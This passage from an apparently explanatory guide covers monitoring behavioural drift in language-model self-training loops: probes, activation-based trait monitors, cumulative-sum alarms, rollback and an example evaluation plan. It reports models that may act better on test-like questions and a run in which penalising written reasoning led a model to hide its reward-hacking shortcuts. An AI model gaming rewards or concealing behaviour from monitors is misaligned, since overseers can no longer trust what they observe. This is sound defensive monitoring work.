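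Very little data went into that threshold. The results section describes a calibration on 18 tasks with three cycles each, or 54 observations, but the methods section gives only six tasks in total. Cycles of the same task also resemble each other, so three of them count for less than three separate observations. The method calls for a different threshold for each type of task, but the results use 0.44 for all three types. The average index was below 0.44 in every domain, but across all tasks the index had a mean of 0.335 and a standard deviation of 0.120. If the values were roughly normal, about a fifth of the tasks would have been above the threshold.

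Sahoo and colleagues report two convergence rates. In one passage they write that 27.5% of tasks converged, "173 of 189", and in another they give the same count as 91.5%. 173 of 189 is 91.5%, while 27.5% would be 52 tasks. But a figure caption gives the share of tasks that did not converge within 20 cycles as 72.5%, which matches the lower rate. They don't explain the difference. They may have used two definitions of convergence, or one of the rates may be left over from an earlier analysis.

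The stopping rules are clearer. A task should end when any of these happens:

- quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row
- the index passes its threshold
- an answer satisfies none of its constraints
- the estimated risk of losing earlier gains gets too high
- the task reaches the maximum number of cycles, which was 20

The framework forecasts the next quality score by extending the trend in past scores by one cycle. It then estimates the risk as the chance that the actual score will fall more than a set margin below the best so far. If the best score is 0.80, the forecast is 0.78, the margin is 0.05 and past scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, the chance is about 16%. After only a few cycles, though, the trend is mostly noise.

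It is unclear whether these rules stopped any task's cycles early. The paper reports 3,780 cycles, which is exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, although tasks converged after eight or nine cycles on average. There was also no comparison run without the safeguards, so the results can't show that the safeguards limited drift.

Some of the paper's advice is still sound for a training loop. Sahoo and colleagues measure drift from the initial model, so small changes that add up over many cycles can be detected. They treat violations of critical constraints as a reason to halt, however much quality has improved. They also recommend saving a checkpoint in every cycle and recalibrating for each new kind of task.

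### Fixed probes and fresh ones

With fixed probes, a developer can compare each reply with the round-zero reply to the same question, which reduces noise. But fixed probes become less reliable over time. A loop that writes its own training problems may produce near-copies of the probes, and a developer who adjusts the loop after every alarm gradually tunes it to pass them.

Fresh probes avoid both problems. They still allow a paired comparison if the developer also runs them on the saved round-zero model the same day, which requires extra sampling. A reasonable compromise is to use one fixed set in every round and keep a reserve set of the same size for confirming alarms and for the release test, replacing the reserve questions after each use.

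A model might also behave better on questions that look like tests. Kaplan had two judge models rate how likely each probe was to come from a test rather than a real user, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Across the 30 questions on self-interest, however, the rating had essentially no correlation with how much the answers drifted. This is reassuring about accidental drift, but it is little evidence about a model that hides a change on purpose. For that case, Kaplan suggests drawing probes unpredictably from real use and reading the model's internal activity, though he tested neither method against such a model.

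### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations. A persona vector is a direction in these numbers that separates replies showing a character trait from replies without it. A developer can track how far training moves the model along such a direction without generating any replies.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven directions in a model's activations, each corresponding to a trait. The traits included honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy. To find each direction, they gave the original model system prompts that embodied the trait and others that contradicted it, then took the difference between the average activations. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the activations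 had moved along each direction. A statistical model, fitted on earlier fine-tuning runs, converted the seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers.

A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned. Among 468 checkpoints from datasets that the monitor had not seen, the monitor, which used seven directions, missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of the 251 others. A monitor built on a single "evil" persona vector missed 8 of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 64 of the others.

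The monitor seldom gave advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired before the behaviour crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen and afterwards in four. Its advantage is that it needs few resources per checkpoint once calibrated, though calibration took 12 fine-tuning runs and 156 scored checkpoints for each model. Without recalibration, the same kind of monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint on a 14-billion-parameter model, and recalibration reduced the misses to 16.4%. It also failed on runs that started from an already misaligned model, even after recalibration.

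An internal reading can also move when the behaviour it is named for has not worsened. Using the same code, Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading, and harmful advice then added about half as much movement. Yet the correct advice did not make the model's answers on self-interest less aligned. Two training runs that differed only in random seed could also differ by about 20% of the full effect of harmful training.

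All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on supplied data, and the harmful data was mostly bad advice that sounded plausible. Nobody has calibrated such a monitor on rounds of self-training. For now, it is better used as a trigger for behavioural testing. If the internal readings jump, the developer runs the full behavioural set early and uses the results to decide what to do next.

### Looking for traits nobody listed

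Probes can find only the changes someone thought to test for. An easy way to look for others is to collect a few thousand replies to varied everyday prompts from both the round-zero model and the latest model, and compare the words they use. For each word, the developer counts the replies that contain it, because one reply that repeats a word forty times would distort a count of total uses. Longer replies are more likely to contain almost any given word, so it helps to cut all replies to the same length first.

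Suppose "honestly" appears in 120 of 2,000 replies before training and 200 of 2,000 after. If the developer compares 5,000 words, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.00001. This rise passes, with a p-value of about 0.000003, but a rise from 2 replies to 6 does not. It is also worth testing short phrases, opening words, punctuation and formatting this way. SAHOO's lexical score also compares word frequencies, but it combines them into one number, which doesn't show which words changed and barely changes when a rare word triples in frequency.

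Word counts won't reveal a change in reasoning or tone that uses ordinary vocabulary, but a person may notice one by reading pairs of replies to the same prompts, one from each model, in random order and without labels. The reader first practices on about thirty pairs with the answers revealed, then tries to say which model wrote which reply in 50 new pairs. Someone who was only guessing would get 32 or more right about 3% of the time. A score that high is evidence that the models differ in a way the reader can see, even if no one has yet described the difference.

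The reader then describes the difference, and the developer turns that description into a probe and tests it on new prompts. Pope and colleagues' tool automates this search, but a person may notice things that a language model treats as normal. Mixing in pairs from two copies of the round-zero model keeps the reader from inventing differences.

### An alarm that adds up small steps

A trait can get worse by a tolerable amount in every round and still end up far from where it began. A cumulative-sum alarm adds up the part of each step that exceeds a tolerated size. Let Dₜ be the drift from round zero at round t, counted as positive in the harmful direction, and let dₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁ be the latest step. The alarm tracks

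Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

from a start of S₀ = 0. Here k is the tolerated step, and the alarm goes off when Sₜ passes the level h. A common choice for k is half the step that the developer wants to catch.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to detect a rise in flattery of 2 percentage points a round, so k is 1. The limit on the total rise is 8 points, and h is 3.1.

| Round | Trained model's flattery rate | Step d | Sum S | Frozen control's rate | Control's S |
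|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | – | 0 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 21.6% | +1.6 | 0.6 | 20.6% | 0 |
| 2 | 23.9% | +2.3 | 1.9 | 19.2% | 0 |
| 3 | 25.1% | +1.2 | 2.1 | 20.9% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 27.2% | +2.1 | **3.2** | 20.3% | 0 |
| 5 | 29.0% | +1.8 | 4.0 | 19.7% | 0 |

The alarm goes off in round four, one round before the total rise passes 8 points. If each rate has a standard error of 1 point, the change from one round to the next would have to reach about 2.8 points to be statistically significant, and none does. Comparing round two with round zero would already have shown that flattery had risen, but would not have shown that it was rising faster than the developer had agreed to accept.

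The sum also detects a rise that follows a fall. Suppose the rates, again invented, are 20.0%, 18.4%, 17.0%, 19.1%, 21.0% and 23.2%. The final rate is 3.2 points above the rate in round zero, well inside the limit. But S stays at zero while the rate falls, then rises to 1.1, 2.0 and 3.2, so the alarm goes off in round five.

Drift of less than k per round can continue for a long time without an alarm. At 0.8 points a round, flattery would rise by 8 points in ten rounds while S stayed near zero. The developer therefore needs the limit on total drift as well. For traits such as length, where both rises and falls matter, a second sum tracks the falls.

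The developer sets h using repeated evaluations of the frozen control. With eleven evaluations, a short program can draw six at random, treat the first as round zero and the others as rounds one to five, and record the highest S. After a few thousand draws, h is the value that the highest S exceeds in only 1% of them. With six traits, this keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole run to about 6%. Because every draw reuses the same eleven evaluations, h is approximate and best rounded up.

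Textbook values of h would be wrong here because they usually assume that the numbers being added are independent. These numbers are not, since a flattery rate that is too high by chance makes one step too large and the next too small.

In the example, the standard error of 1 point and a k of 1 give an h of about 3.1. With a quarter as many replies, the standard error doubles and h rises to about 7.4, so the alarm would not have gone off in any of the five rounds. If the control's sum passes h, something in the evaluation has probably changed, and the developer should find out what changed before acting on the trained model's score.

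### Choosing a response

After any alarm, the developer should first pause training and repeat the measurement on the saved checkpoint, using the reserve probes and the frozen control. Repeating the measurement takes far less time than another round of training, and it guards against exaggeration, which is common in results that stand out. The developer should treat the checkpoint as unsafe until the repeat is finished only if the model gives real help with a severe harmful request that it used to refuse.

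If the change is real, the right response depends on its cause. Recalibration is enough when the model's confidence has shifted but the model still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

If the selected answers show more of the trait than a plain sample from the same model does, the selection rule favors the trait and needs changing. The stored training sets make this easy to check. Changing the rule doesn't undo what the model has already learned, so training should resume from a checkpoint that was still within the limits.

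Restarting from round zero suits drift that builds up a little in each round of continued training, as long as the developer first removes from the latest outputs any answers that show the trait.

A rollback is better for a sudden change, because the previous checkpoint is probably sound and keeps most of the earlier gains. It also requires discarding the answers the rejected model wrote and any judge built from that model. The cumulative sum should return to its value at the restored checkpoint, because resetting it to zero would ignore the drift already present there.

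The developer should stop the loop if the same alarm returns after a rule change, if nobody can explain a serious change, or if the target has stopped improving. In these cases, another round adds risk for little gain.

### When more rounds stop helping the target

*Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*, by Wu, Yang and Sun, gives a theoretical reason to expect the target itself to peak. It studies linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later model learns from new inputs that the previous model has labelled.

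Repeated self-training averages away noise that the first model picked up from its labels, but it also loses some of the true pattern. The model has more weights than there are examples, so each new fit recovers only the part of the previous model that its examples cover. As an invented example, suppose the error from noise is 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 over five successive models, while the error from the lost pattern is 0, 1, 2.5, 4.5 and 7. The total is 8, 5, 4.5, 5.5 and 7.5, so the third model has the lowest total error.

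The theory proves that the error follows such a U-shaped curve and gives a way to choose the stopping point from the data. Neural-network experiments showed the same pattern. But the theory doesn't give a number of rounds for a language model, whose loop also selects among answers. It also covers only the error on the target. Flattery or lost refusals could exceed their limits well before that error reaches its lowest point.

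The developer can track accuracy on held-out problems and go back to the best earlier round after two rounds in a row without improvement. They should then test that round on new questions to check the choice.

### Keeping the monitored measure out of training

If a developer responds to a problem revealed by a monitor by adding the monitor's score to the reward, the score will improve, but the developer may lose the ability to see the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning in that run.

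Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the model was not taking fewer shortcuts. According to the report passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

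A monitor that read only the reasoning would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning them in the first run. Google cites this case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

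The same mistake can happen with any trait in a self-training loop. It can still be worthwhile to subtract a judge's flattery score when choosing training answers, but that score is then no longer independent evidence, so a different judge has to check the result with different probes. Trying many versions of a loop and keeping the one with the best monitoring scores also makes those scores less independent, though to a lesser degree.

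### An example plan for a five-round maths loop

In this plan, the developer runs the full set after rounds three and five and a small set after rounds one, two and four. The small set is part of the full one, so its scores can be compared across all five rounds. The limits are examples, and a model that gives medical advice would need stricter ones than a maths tutor.

| Trait | Probes (small set in brackets) | Limit, compared with round zero | Response once confirmed |
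|---|---|---|---|
| Target: maths accuracy | 200 held-out problems, 64 answers each (100 problems, 16 answers) | No gain in two successive rounds | Stop and return to the best earlier round |
| Length | Token counts from all replies, by type of task | Median up or down by 25%; share cut off up by 5 points | Correct the selection scores for length; check accuracy on long problems |
| Coverage | The same maths answers | Pass@16 down by 5 points | Roll back; reward uncommon correct solutions |
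| Calibration | 2,000 multiple-choice questions (600) | Confidence gap moved by 0.05; AUROC down by 0.04 | Recalibrate if only the gap moved; otherwise remove repeated passes and truncated sampling |
| Refusals | 250 harmful requests and 250 harmless look-alikes, four replies each (50 and 50) | Either rate moved by 5 points; any new help with a severe request | Roll back; start the next attempt with refusals mixed into the data |
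| Sycophancy | 400 questions in neutral, wrong-guess and right-guess versions (100) | Effect of a wrong guess up by 10 points | Change the selection rule and restart from round zero |
| Unlisted traits | Word counts from 2,000 everyday replies; 50 blind pairs (none) | A word passes the corrected test; the reader gets 32 pairs right | Name the difference, write a probe and test every checkpoint |

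The full set takes about 20,000 replies and the small one about 2,900. Running both sets on the trained model and the frozen control over the five rounds takes just under 100,000 replies, and the nine full evaluations of the round-zero model beforehand take another 180,000. Repeating the behavioural probes with reasoning switched off adds to this. A team that can't run this many can cut the most by sampling fewer maths answers in the nine early evaluations, but this makes the null for coverage less precise. With only 50 requests of each kind, the small refusal test will detect a collapse in refusals but miss a 5-point fall, so the decision to release has to wait for the full set after round five.
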